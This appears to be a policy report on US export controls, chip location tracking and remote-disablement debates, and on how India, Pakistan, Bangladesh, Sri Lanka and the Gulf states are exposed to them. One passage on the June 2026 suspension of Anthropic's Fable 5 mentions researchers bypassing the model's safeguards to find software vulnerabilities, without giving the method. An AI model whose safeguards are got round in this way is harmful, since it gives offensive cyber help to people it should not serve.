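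Sellers now need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips when they know the chips will serve a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. The restricted customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is the main target, but the embargo list has long included African states such as Sudan, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A foreign data centre could therefore refuse to rent a large cluster to a company based in Kinshasa.

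The rule measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The threshold is a TPP of 12,000,000. A data centre crosses it by providing the restricted customers with the equivalent of about 760 H100s, which is a large cluster for a university but a small part of a commercial data centre.

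Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work as a single whole. Operators therefore cannot stay below the threshold simply by dividing work between linked buildings. Three linked sites that each rent 300 H100s to Chinese companies provide about 14.2 million TPP in total and need a licence. If the sites were separate, each would provide about 4.7 million and fall below the limit. The firm suggests that operators consider keeping the computers that serve restricted customers separate from the rest.

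The obligation also applies after a chip's first sale. If a data centre bought GPUs for local hospitals and later rented them to a Chinese developer, the change of use could itself require a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase. Local assembly does not remove the obligation, because this rule lacks the usual US exemption for foreign-made goods with only a small share of American content.

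Data centres that already served restricted customers on a large scale have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster also says that BIS makes "contestable" claims about whether some of these earlier rentals were lawful. This may be the most worrying part of the rule for foreign buyers, because companies that had followed published American advice learned that the terms on machines they had already installed could change.

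The same rule sets out which countries need a licence to receive advanced chips. It restores earlier requirements for three groups of countries, which include the Gulf monarchies and Pakistan, and adds Brazil and four Southeast Asian states. India and most of Africa and Latin America are outside those groups. The rule also formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a tiered worldwide licensing system. Commerce had already declined to enforce that rule after protests from industry and American partners and allies, so foreign objections can affect these controls.

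The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." A foreign ministry that has spent years building contacts at BIS may now find that other parts of the US government make the decisions. Anyone can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so a foreign government can still object formally. Its comment would put its view on the official record, which is rare on this subject.

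### Nvidia's condition for foreign neoclouds

Nvidia's requirement is a company policy, with no comment period and no public route of appeal. It applies to "non-US Neocloud providers", according to the company's statement of 30 November. A BIS auditor would see which chips such a provider has and where they are. Nvidia also receives the tool's maintenance readings.

The requirement may have grown out of a narrower one. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers in that region reportedly had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. A provider could in principle operate without partner status, though operating without chips would be much harder.

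Nvidia's announcement of the policy leaves out several details that matter to governments. It gives no start date and no penalty for refusing, though the obvious penalty would be to stop supplying the customer. Nvidia also did not say whether the duty covers chips that a neocloud already owns, which is a practical problem for owners of Hopper chips because these can join the system but cannot prove their configuration through it. "Non-US" could refer to the location of the company's headquarters or of the data centre, so it is unclear whether the policy covers an American neocloud operating in São Paulo.

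Nvidia also left unclear whether government-owned clouds count as neoclouds. A ministry that runs GPUs only for its own staff is not a neocloud in the ordinary sense. A state-owned company that rents computing power to local start-ups probably is one, and many governments are building national clouds of this kind. If the company also hosts tax records or military work, Nvidia's software would run on servers that the government considers sensitive. Nvidia could resolve this by publishing a definition or an exemption, but its announcement contains neither.

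In the same announcement, Nvidia said it is setting up a national security team, staffed by people who previously worked in government, to work with the American intelligence community. This could make foreign officials more suspicious. Nothing in the announcement indicates that the team or any intelligence agency will receive readings from Fleet Intelligence, but Nvidia doesn't promise that they won't.

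Businesses' early reaction has been more resigned than angry. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a regional base in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the November rule risked "vilifying an entire region" and complained that honest Malaysian customers who had already passed screening now faced more checks. But if promising to install Fleet Intelligence would help win approval for chips, he said, "then, by all means, we're going to do it". This is one American seller's view, and it shows how much a supplier can ask for when its product is scarce. A government that keeps secrets on its servers may be less willing to accept the software.

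### The argument in Washington

Industry opponents of the Chip Security Act warn that a loss of trust will reduce American firms' sales abroad, while supporters expect BIS to approve exports more freely. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text from July, includes the supporters' argument in its findings, which predict "increased flexibility in export controls" and "streamlined and larger shipments" for international partners. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* cites the same finding in its report on the committee's approval of the bill.

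A finding does not oblige BIS to approve anything, so a government that accepts tracking makes a definite concession with no guarantee that American officials will approve sales in return. According to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a news report from June 2026, supporters expected the bill to make sales to Malaysia and Indonesia safer, but five months later BIS imposed new licence requirements on both countries. Accepting tracking could still help buyers win approval, since no tracking law was in force at the time and BIS cited the risk of diversion, which tracking is supposed to reduce.

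The chip industry is also divided. In the letter that prompted the June report, a group of companies backed the bill and strongly disputed the claim that it would harm American sales abroad. Some support comes from businesses that stand to gain, such as GeoComply, which sells location checks. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues that smugglers succeed because exporters cannot compare a chip's declared destination with its real one, which is a fair description of the problem.

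The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that a mechanism meant to secure chips could create new vulnerabilities in them. Any channel that lets an outsider query a chip adds code that an attacker can study, and the risk is greater if the channel can also change what the chip does. The committee's text partly addresses this objection, since an audit or inventory adds no code to the chip, and software running on existing hardware is easier to repair than a fixed circuit. The remaining risk depends on what Commerce chooses. If it chooses network checks for every chip, the security of those checks will matter to every hospital and bank that uses the chips.

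Despite the industry's public resistance to tracking, Nvidia privately told Representative Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 report in *MIT Technology Review*. The account is second-hand and Foster is one of the bill's leaders, so on its own it would deserve some caution. Nvidia's later decision to make its own tracking tool compulsory makes it much more believable. That decision doesn't show how well tracking would withstand a determined smuggler, and CSET's researchers see serious weaknesses there.

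Some supporters think the bill is too weak. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits could be predictable, which would let a smuggler prepare for them. Rehman would prefer random or short-notice inspections, like those used for nuclear sites. These would catch more cheating, but a host government would have to let foreign-approved inspectors into a data centre with little warning.

### China's complaint about the H20

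Many governments probably first heard of kill switches in AI chips from China. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market, reducing its performance to meet the US export limits of the time. The US government halted its sale in April 2025, and in mid-July Nvidia announced that the government would allow sales again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and hand over supporting documents.

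In its public notice, the regulator mainly cited American legislators' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and unnamed American AI experts' descriptions of Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It was right about the legislators, since Congress was then considering the Chip Security Act, but the bill had not passed and so could not have required Nvidia to add anything to the H20. On shutdown technology, the regulator treated research proposals as finished products. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and China had a commercial reason to raise doubts because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

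Nvidia denied the allegation at once. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* in English and Chinese. Reber argued that a control built permanently into a chip is a single point of failure that hackers would eventually find. His example was the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found security flaws in it. The post also urged policymakers in Washington not to demand such controls.

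Reber accepted remote software that finds or wipes a lost phone, because the owner chooses whether to switch it on. That distinction suited Nvidia in August 2025, when its customers could decide whether to let the company monitor their chips. The November 2026 announcement takes that choice away from foreign neoclouds. Owners can still inspect Fleet Intelligence, and Nvidia maintains that the software cannot stop a chip, so the announcement does not contradict the company's denial of kill switches. But a government that relied on Nvidia's 2025 assurance that monitoring would be the owner's decision has seen the company change its terms within sixteen months.

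## India, Pakistan and the rest of South Asia

In June 2026 India's government asked Washington to promise that it would not suddenly cut off access to American AI. The request is the closest any South Asian government has come to an official position on kill switches, but it concerned AI models, not chips. No government in the region is known to have published a view on tracking or disabling chips, so the evidence on chips comes mostly from trade rules, purchases and outside commentators.

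### The June 2026 cutoff

The American company Anthropic released two versions of a new AI model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic received an export control order from the US government on 12 June at 5:21 pm Washington time, almost 3 am the next day in Delhi. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

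Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, though the order did not require it to cut off Americans. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, so an Indian company that had built a product on Fable 5 could fall back on a weaker model if it knew where its software used Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that sales platforms and coding tools might be calling Fable 5 in the background. The firm called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

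Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it trained a new filter to block the technique. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, confirmed the change and said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

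A security report by one American company about another triggered the cutoff, and Indian users lost access along with everyone else. India had done nothing to provoke it, and good relations with Washington could not have protected those users.

### What Washington told India

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, raised the matter in Washington on 25 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. He was there for a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to build AI supply chains without China. Seth (2026) reported in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’* that Krishnan said there was an understanding that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off", and added, "I think that was an assurance."

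The phrase "kill switch" is the newspaper's. In *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI, Krishnan himself complained that "we can't have abrupt cutoffs" in a technology meant for wide use. He also described the American answer a little differently there, as a promise that access would not be a problem for "trusted partners". This version is weaker, because Washington decides who counts as trusted and could change its mind.

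Both accounts describe what American officials told Krishnan in conversation. He cited no document, and neither government has published one. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary for economic affairs, was more guarded with ANI. He called the talks "not quite right for public consumption" and said the United States would continue a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models, according to *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). Both his remarks and the promise, which covers technology only "once it is provided", leave room for a long wait before India gets the next model.

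It is doubtful that the assurance covers chips. "Technology" could include them, but the talks were about Anthropic's models, and none of the published remarks mentions chips, chip licences or tracking. If the assurance did cover chips, it would rule out disabling GPUs that India had already received, but it would not prevent Washington from refusing later orders, and it would not restrict location checks. India would need a written text before it could rely on the assurance for hardware.

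### Why a model can vanish overnight and a chip cannot

Fable 5 runs on computers controlled by Anthropic and its cloud partners. A user in Bengaluru sends each question to them over the internet, so Anthropic can end the service by not replying, without access to any equipment in India.

GPUs in Indian data centres can run without permission from abroad. If, as Nvidia says, its chips have no kill switches, an American order could cut off new chips and updates but could not stop the GPUs already installed. Only chips designed to allow it, such as those with an operating licence that expires, could be stopped from abroad.

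Ownership matters as well as location. An American cloud company can lock a customer out of its chips even if they are in a data centre in Mumbai.

| What an Indian user depends on | Who controls the computers | What a foreign order could do |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model such as Fable 5 | The developer and its cloud partners | End access at once |
| A foreign company's cloud service in India | The foreign company | Lock the customer out at once |
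| Indian-owned GPUs of the kind now on sale | The Indian owner | Stop new sales, updates and support |
| Indian-owned GPUs that need an operating licence (not on the market) | The Indian owner, while the licence lasts | Stop or slow the chips when the licence expires |

India had already seen a foreign company lock out an Indian customer. Nayara Energy, which is 49 per cent owned by the Russian state oil company Rosneft, runs a large oil refinery at Vadinar in Gujarat. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended the company's email and messaging services. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft had restored the services by the time of a hearing on 30 July.

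Indian commentators often cite Nayara as evidence of a foreign kill switch. The case is good evidence about hosted services, because Microsoft cut off a company that was breaking no Indian law while India's foreign ministry was publicly rejecting such unilateral sanctions. But nobody disabled a chip, and the refinery kept working. The EU imposed the sanctions, so a promise from the US government alone would not have helped Nayara.

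The two cases suggest that India's most exposed systems are the ones it rents. A ministry could reduce the risk by running an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, on Indian-owned GPUs. The developer could not then switch the model off, even if ordered to. The ministry would still depend on foreign suppliers for its next generation of chips.

### From the second tier to partner status

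India was worried about chip supply before the Fable 5 episode. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. India was in the second tier with most of the world, including Pakistan, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka.

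Each second-tier country had a general limit of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards the limit, and companies that accepted strict security conditions could apply for much larger allowances. The limit would have mattered to India within two years. Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026) reports that Yotta, an Indian data-centre company, is preparing to buy 95,000 Nvidia chips, mostly for delivery in the first half of 2027. That is nearly twice the old national limit in number of chips, and each one is considerably more powerful than an H100.

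The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before the limit had any effect. India now needs no country-wide licence for advanced chips, and it is not among the five countries that BIS identified in November as having a higher risk of diversion. India's position has improved a good deal since January 2025, but a later administration could reverse the American decisions that improved it.

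India has moved closer to Washington. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 without India, which joined in February 2026. That same month, the two governments said in a joint trade statement that they would significantly increase trade in technology products, including GPUs, but they gave no quantities. In November India also joined the San Francisco Declaration, another US-led agreement on AI supply chains. Helberg said it covers semiconductors, minerals, energy and manufacturing, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

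These commitments show that India wants to be part of the American supply chain, but public accounts of them do not mention tracking, so they are not evidence that India accepts it.

### Indian views on tracking are mostly not Indian, or not official

*The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article in the Indian trade magazine Dataquest, warns that a tracking mandate would push friendly countries away from American technology and that Chinese companies would advertise their products as "tracking-free". Its author is Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade association whose members sell the hardware and cloud services in question. Flynn describes foreign doubts about the security of American technology as "unfounded". The article quotes no Indian official and does not discuss India, so it is not good evidence of Indian opposition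 to the Act.

One of Flynn's points could still worry an Indian ministry. He objected that the version of the bill then before the House Foreign Affairs Committee raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", meaning checks on what a chip is computing. A government might tolerate Washington knowing where its chips are but object strongly to reports on what they are computing.

Indian analysts have been calmer. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had drawn up a whitelist of approved customers in parts of Asia. For *New rules of AI chip access*, Singal (2026) asked several consultants what this meant for India. They expected slower purchases and more paperwork, especially for start-ups and small cloud companies that lack compliance staff. Pareekh Jain, a consultant, predicted that buyers everywhere would soon face the same background checks. Soumen Mandal of the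 research firm Counterpoint thought India would remain "insulated" because Nvidia sees it as a growth market rather than an export-control risk.

Mandal may be too confident. The reported shipments to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company already give American investigators a reason to look at India, and Nvidia's tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds makes no exception for favoured markets. India's press covered the requirement largely as American news. Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), a wire report published in India the day after the announcement, presented it in the context of Jensen Huang's upcoming appearance before the Senate. No Indian minister is known to have responded to the requirement or taken a position on the Chip Security Act.

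Yotta has the most at stake. It rents out GPUs and has its headquarters in India, so it probably counts as a "non-US Neocloud". If Yotta completes its order and the requirement applies, the number of GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers could nearly double. Both kinds of chip on order support the tool's identity check.

Yotta should be able to pass location checks fairly easily if a trusted server is nearby. The new chips are meant for a data centre in the Delhi area. If a chip replied to a server in Delhi within 3 milliseconds, it would have to be within 300 km of that server, which rules out both China and Pakistan. If the nearest server were in Singapore, more than 4,000 km away, even the fastest possible reply from Delhi would not rule out much of China.

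### How much India depends on Nvidia

The Indian government's main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, began in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years. Private companies own the GPUs it offers, and the government subsidises researchers and start-ups who rent them, though reports often say that the mission has bought GPUs. The mission had signed up about 38,000 GPUs by the end of 2025, and in February 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that another 20,000 would follow.

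Most of the GPUs appear to come from Nvidia. The first batch, announced in January 2025, had 18,693 GPUs, of which 77 per cent were Nvidia H100s (12,896) or H200s (1,480). Later batches also included chips from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google, so Nvidia's share could now be lower. Because those companies are also American, buying from them protects India in a dispute with Nvidia but gives it very little protection against decisions by the US government.

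The mission's chips belong to cloud companies, which matters for tracking. Nvidia names Yotta, L&T and E2E Networks as partners in building India's AI infrastructure, and says Yotta's cloud, with over 20,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, serves public-sector customers. If all three count as neoclouds, Nvidia's software will run on machines that do work for the Indian state, although the state is not Nvidia's customer. The ministry could object through its contracts with the companies, but there is no public sign that it has.

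Private purchases are now much larger than the government's programme. Yotta's chief executive, Sunil Gupta, told Business Standard that 50,000 Vera Rubin chips and their networking would cost about $7.5 billion, six times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. Yotta's order also includes 45,000 earlier GB300 chips. Gupta described the order in August as "in the process", so the sale was not yet complete. AMI Intelligence, a Hyderabad company, had placed a binding order for 9,000 Vera Rubin chips.

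Yotta announced its plans less than two months after Fable 5 came back. The cutoff evidently did not deter Yotta from buying American hardware, but a private company weighs the risk differently from a defence ministry, and no other supplier could easily match Nvidia's performance and software. Yotta also placed the order before Nvidia made tracking compulsory, so the order is not evidence that Yotta accepted the new condition.

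### An Indian GPU

Vaishnaw said in early 2025 that India would have its own GPU within three to five years. Money for it would have to come from outside the IndiaAI Mission's original plan, because none of the mission's seven spending programmes was for designing chips. India also launched a ₹76,000 crore semiconductor programme in 2021, but most of that money supports factories and packaging plants.

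If India designed its own GPU, no foreign company could add a tracking function or an expiring licence without India's agreement, but India could still lose its supply of chips. Tata Electronics is building a chip factory at Dholera in Gujarat for processes of 28 nanometres and larger, while Nvidia's Vera Rubin uses a 3-nanometre process. For at least the first few years, a foreign manufacturer would have to make any competitive Indian GPU. That would most likely be TSMC, which must follow US export rules. The leading chip-design software is American, and the US government briefly restricted its sale to China in 2025.

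If the first Indian GPU arrives in 2029, Indian companies will also compare its performance with that of whatever Nvidia is selling that year. A slower chip could still be useful for tax records or military systems, where continuity matters more than speed, but it would be a poor substitute for the 95,000 chips that Yotta wants for commercial customers.

### Build, diversify or rely on Washington

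The June cutoff revived a debate in India about how much of the technology the country needs to own. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, has argued that India should aim to lead the world in using AI. On this view, India gains most by applying good models to health, farming and public services, whoever made them. Vivek Raghavan of the Indian start-up Sarvam AI has warned of "technological colonisation". Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026), published three days after the order, said the order strengthened the case for Raghavan's warning.

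The cutoff supports the case for building Indian models, because nobody abroad could have switched off a model that ran on Indian-owned machines. It is weaker support for complete independence, because Sarvam's model was trained on American chips. In April 2025 the Indian government chose Sarvam to build a national language model and gave it the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months. If Washington had blocked the sale of those chips, Sarvam could not have built the model.

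Nilekani's approach has a different weakness. A hospital that treats foreign models as interchangeable can switch suppliers in a few days if an order affects only one of them. In June 2026, other American models remained available. An order covering every advanced American model would leave India with Chinese, European and domestic models, which the hospital would need to have tested beforehand.

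Krishnan draws on both views. He told ANI that no country can build all of AI alone, and that supply chains should depend less on any single place. Indian government sources told ANI that they support Indian models to achieve "strategic autonomy", India's long-standing term for avoiding dependence on any one power. The government buys American chips and seeks assurances from Washington, but it also pays for Indian models, much as it built its own satellite navigation system while continuing to use GPS.

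Diversifying chip supply is the hardest part of this policy. The obvious alternative to an American chip is a Chinese one, and India has treated Chinese equipment as a security risk since a deadly border clash in 2020. That year it began requiring companies from neighbouring countries to get special clearance to bid for public contracts. A ministry afraid of an American kill switch is therefore unlikely to feel safer with Huawei, so the theory that tracking will drive buyers to China fits India poorly. India is more likely to respond to its fears by spending on domestic chips and models, or by bargaining harder with Washington, than by placing a large order for Chinese processors.

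### Pakistan

Pakistan has a weaker position with American suppliers because advanced AI chips need a US licence to go there. Washington has also placed many Pakistani companies on its Entity List, often because of suspected links to the country's nuclear and missile programmes. Organisations on the list need a licence for most American technology. Pakistani cloud companies advertise Nvidia GPUs for rent, so civilian buyers can get some, but a defence agency has little hope of buying them lawfully, with or without tracking.

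This difference between neighbours complicates location checks. Amritsar in India, where a buyer needs no licence, is about 50 km from Lahore in Pakistan, where a buyer needs one. That distance is within the usual error of a timing check, so the check might not show which city a chip was in. To place a chip within 50 km, a server in Amritsar would need a reply within half a millisecond, and even that would not prove which side of the border the chip was on. BIS would probably need an inspection or some other evidence.

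China is Pakistan's main partner in much of its digital infrastructure. Huawei supplied the camera and surveillance network in Lahore, and China Mobile owns Zong, one of the country's largest mobile operators. There is much less evidence of Chinese AI accelerators in Pakistan than of Chinese cameras, telecoms equipment and ordinary servers. If Pakistan buys Huawei's AI chips in quantity, it will be hard to tell whether officials objected to location tracking and kill switches in American chips or simply expected Washington to refuse a licence.

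Pakistan's clearest experience of unwanted remote access involves a Chinese supplier, Huawei. The BBC reported in 2019 that staff of the Punjab Safe Cities Authority, which runs the Lahore network, had found Wi-Fi cards in the cabinets of its surveillance cameras. The authority had the cards removed in 2017 because of the risk of misuse. Huawei said that its bidding documents had mentioned the cards and that they were for diagnosing faults remotely. There is no evidence that anyone misused them. The authority kept the rest of the system, which shows that a Pakistani agency can object to a remote connection in Chinese equipment and still keep using the equipment.

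Pakistan's government is not known to have commented on the Chip Security Act, Fleet Intelligence or remote disablement, and it may have little reason to. Pakistan already needs a licence for each shipment, so it might even benefit from tracking if American officials accepted it as proof that chips had stayed in a civilian data centre. But a register of Pakistan's AI hardware would interest India's government as well as America's, and Pakistan could reasonably worry about who might eventually see it.

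### Bangladesh and Sri Lanka

Bangladesh and Sri Lanka face no country-wide licence requirement for advanced American chips, and neither is on BIS's November list of diversion risks. Neither government is known to have made an official statement on chip tracking or disablement. Both countries buy few AI chips, so their officials may never have had to consider the question.

Bangladesh relies on both China and the United States for its national data centre. The Chinese company ZTE built the centre at Kaliakoir, north of Dhaka, with a Chinese loan. The state company that runs it later chose Oracle, an American firm, to provide a government cloud there. ZTE has no evident power to stop Oracle's service, but Oracle could in principle suspend it, as Microsoft did with Nayara's email, even though the computers are in Bangladesh. The terms of its contract with Oracle probably matter more to Bangladesh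 at present than any feature in a chip.

Sri Lanka has even less at stake in hardware for now. Its users mostly reach advanced AI through services hosted abroad, so a repeat of June's cutoff would affect them immediately. A tracking rule would matter only to the few organisations that import AI servers. If the Chip Security Act becomes law, those organisations will have to meet its conditions even if their government takes no position.

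## The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has offered to let Washington monitor its AI chips more closely than any American law requires. In February 2026 G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, proposed a system to show American officials where its chips are and whether anyone is misusing them. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so the offer comes close to an official position. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, has promised not to buy from Huawei. Both companies wanted very large numbers of Nvidia chips and needed American permission to get them.

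### What Washington feared

American officials worried that chips sent to Abu Dhabi would benefit China. G42 had built infrastructure with Huawei, and Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) cites a Financial Times report about a 2022 US intelligence assessment. According to that assessment, G42 had passed technology to Huawei that helped China improve its PL-15 and PL-17 missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". The Biden administration considered adding the company to the Entity List.

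G42 cut its business ties with Chinese companies in November 2023, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). It also removed its Huawei equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* adds that the deal gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology. Some American politicians doubt that G42 fully broke with China. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report, cites press accounts that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm.

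Semafor describes strict security at G42's data centres. The company uses only Western hardware, to avoid Chinese backdoors, and does not let Chinese nationals work there. It keeps the AI computers physically separate from cameras and cooling systems, so a hacker cannot reach them through a weaker device. It also watches for jumps in computing load that could mean a customer is training a very large model.

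The UAE has also worried about American access to its data. The 2018 US Cloud Act obliges American technology companies to hand over customer data in criminal investigations, even when the data is stored abroad. The UAE saw this law, and similar Chinese laws, as weakening its control over its own data. This concern did not extend to anyone shutting down Emirati computers.

### The terms of the chip licences

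The UAE and the United States agreed on a framework for technology cooperation during President Trump's visit in May 2025. Zawya's *UAE-US framework on advanced technology cooperation* lists its main terms as joint commitments to protect the technology, a working group to monitor progress, and a 1-gigawatt (GW) data centre in Abu Dhabi as part of a planned 5 GW campus. The UAE had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

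Under the security rules, called the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), approved Emirati organisations that buy controlled American technology must accept regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025). The controls follow an American cybersecurity standard, and G42 lists staff screening, continuous logging and restricted access among them.

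These rules did not bring quick results. In October 2025 Washington approved chip exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle. It did not approve exports to G42 until 19 November, when it also approved them for Humain. G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

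The detailed conditions were not made public, and Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that people familiar with the approvals declined to describe the conditions. It is therefore unclear whether the licences require electronic location checks or only audits and reports. G42 said at the time that the RTE would govern its chips, so the published RTE rules are the best guide to the Emirati terms.

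The clearest public concession on the Saudi side concerns Huawei. Three weeks before the approval, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had given American officials detailed guarantees, including one not to buy Huawei equipment. "In our case, I will never do that," he said, as quoted by The Japan Times (2025), though the promise binds only Humain and not the whole kingdom.

Senate Democrats suggest that money influenced the Emirati approvals. Days before Trump took office, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, rejected the suggestion at a congressional hearing. TNW notes that there has been no finding of improper conduct, and the order of events does not prove a connection.

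### How many chips

Far more AI chips have been announced for the Gulf than have been confirmed as delivered. The Associated Press (2025) reported that Microsoft had more than 21,000 Nvidia GPUs in the UAE by November 2025, under licences issued by the Biden administration. The first chips under the newer arrangements reached the UAE in May 2026. Most of the large figures for Saudi Arabia are plans, which Hancock lists in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (2026).

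| Buyer | Permission or plan | What has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | Licences from the Biden administration | More than 21,000 GPUs |
| The UAE as a whole | Up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, under a preliminary agreement of May 2025 | This is a ceiling, not an order |
| G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent, November 2025 | A first batch reached the UAE in May 2026; the ambassador gave no number |
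| Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent, November 2025 | Several sites use Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm technology |
| Humain | About 27,000 Nvidia GPUs, starting in late 2026 | Planned |
| Humain | 600,000 Nvidia chips | Stated aim |

G42's 35,000 chips are about a third of its annual share under the preliminary agreement. Humain's latest plan allows up to 84 megawatts for about 27,000 GPUs, or roughly 3.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 5 GW campus could run about 1.6 million GPUs, and filling it would take more than three years even at 500,000 a year. A buyer with plans on this scale needs American approval repeatedly.

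### G42's offer to be monitored

G42 said in February 2026 that its proposed monitoring system, which it calls a "common operating picture", would give continuous, verifiable information on the location, control and authorised use of its American chips. The company also intends to track computing work by the token, the small unit of text that an AI model reads or writes. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) describes the tracking as a replacement for periodic audits.

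Helberg told Congress that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to G42's clusters. Combs quotes him in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (2026) as calling the system a voluntary pilot that other large companies might copy.

G42's proposal goes well beyond a location check. Fleet Intelligence might reveal that a model is being trained, whereas G42 proposes to record the work itself. Flynn, the American trade association official, objected to checks of this kind, yet G42, which is close to the Emirati government, volunteered for them. G42 did not say in its announcement whether American officials would see only totals or also details of customers' work, which matters a great deal to a foreign bank or ministry that rents computers in Abu Dhabi.

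The system may also be less advanced than the publicity suggests. G42 announced an "intent to develop" it in February. In April the State Department said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). After July, the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* described it as a pilot.

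Location tracking is probably less of a drawback for the UAE than for other buyers, because the site of its 5 GW campus is already public. A defence ministry with a few hundred hidden GPUs, by contrast, would reveal a secret by reporting where they are.

### The July 2026 rule and the war with Iran

On 10 July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began letting the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. The eight include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Everyone else in the country still needs a licence. The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations, so the national oil company, ADNOC, cannot use it. Saudi Arabia and Qatar received no similar exemption.

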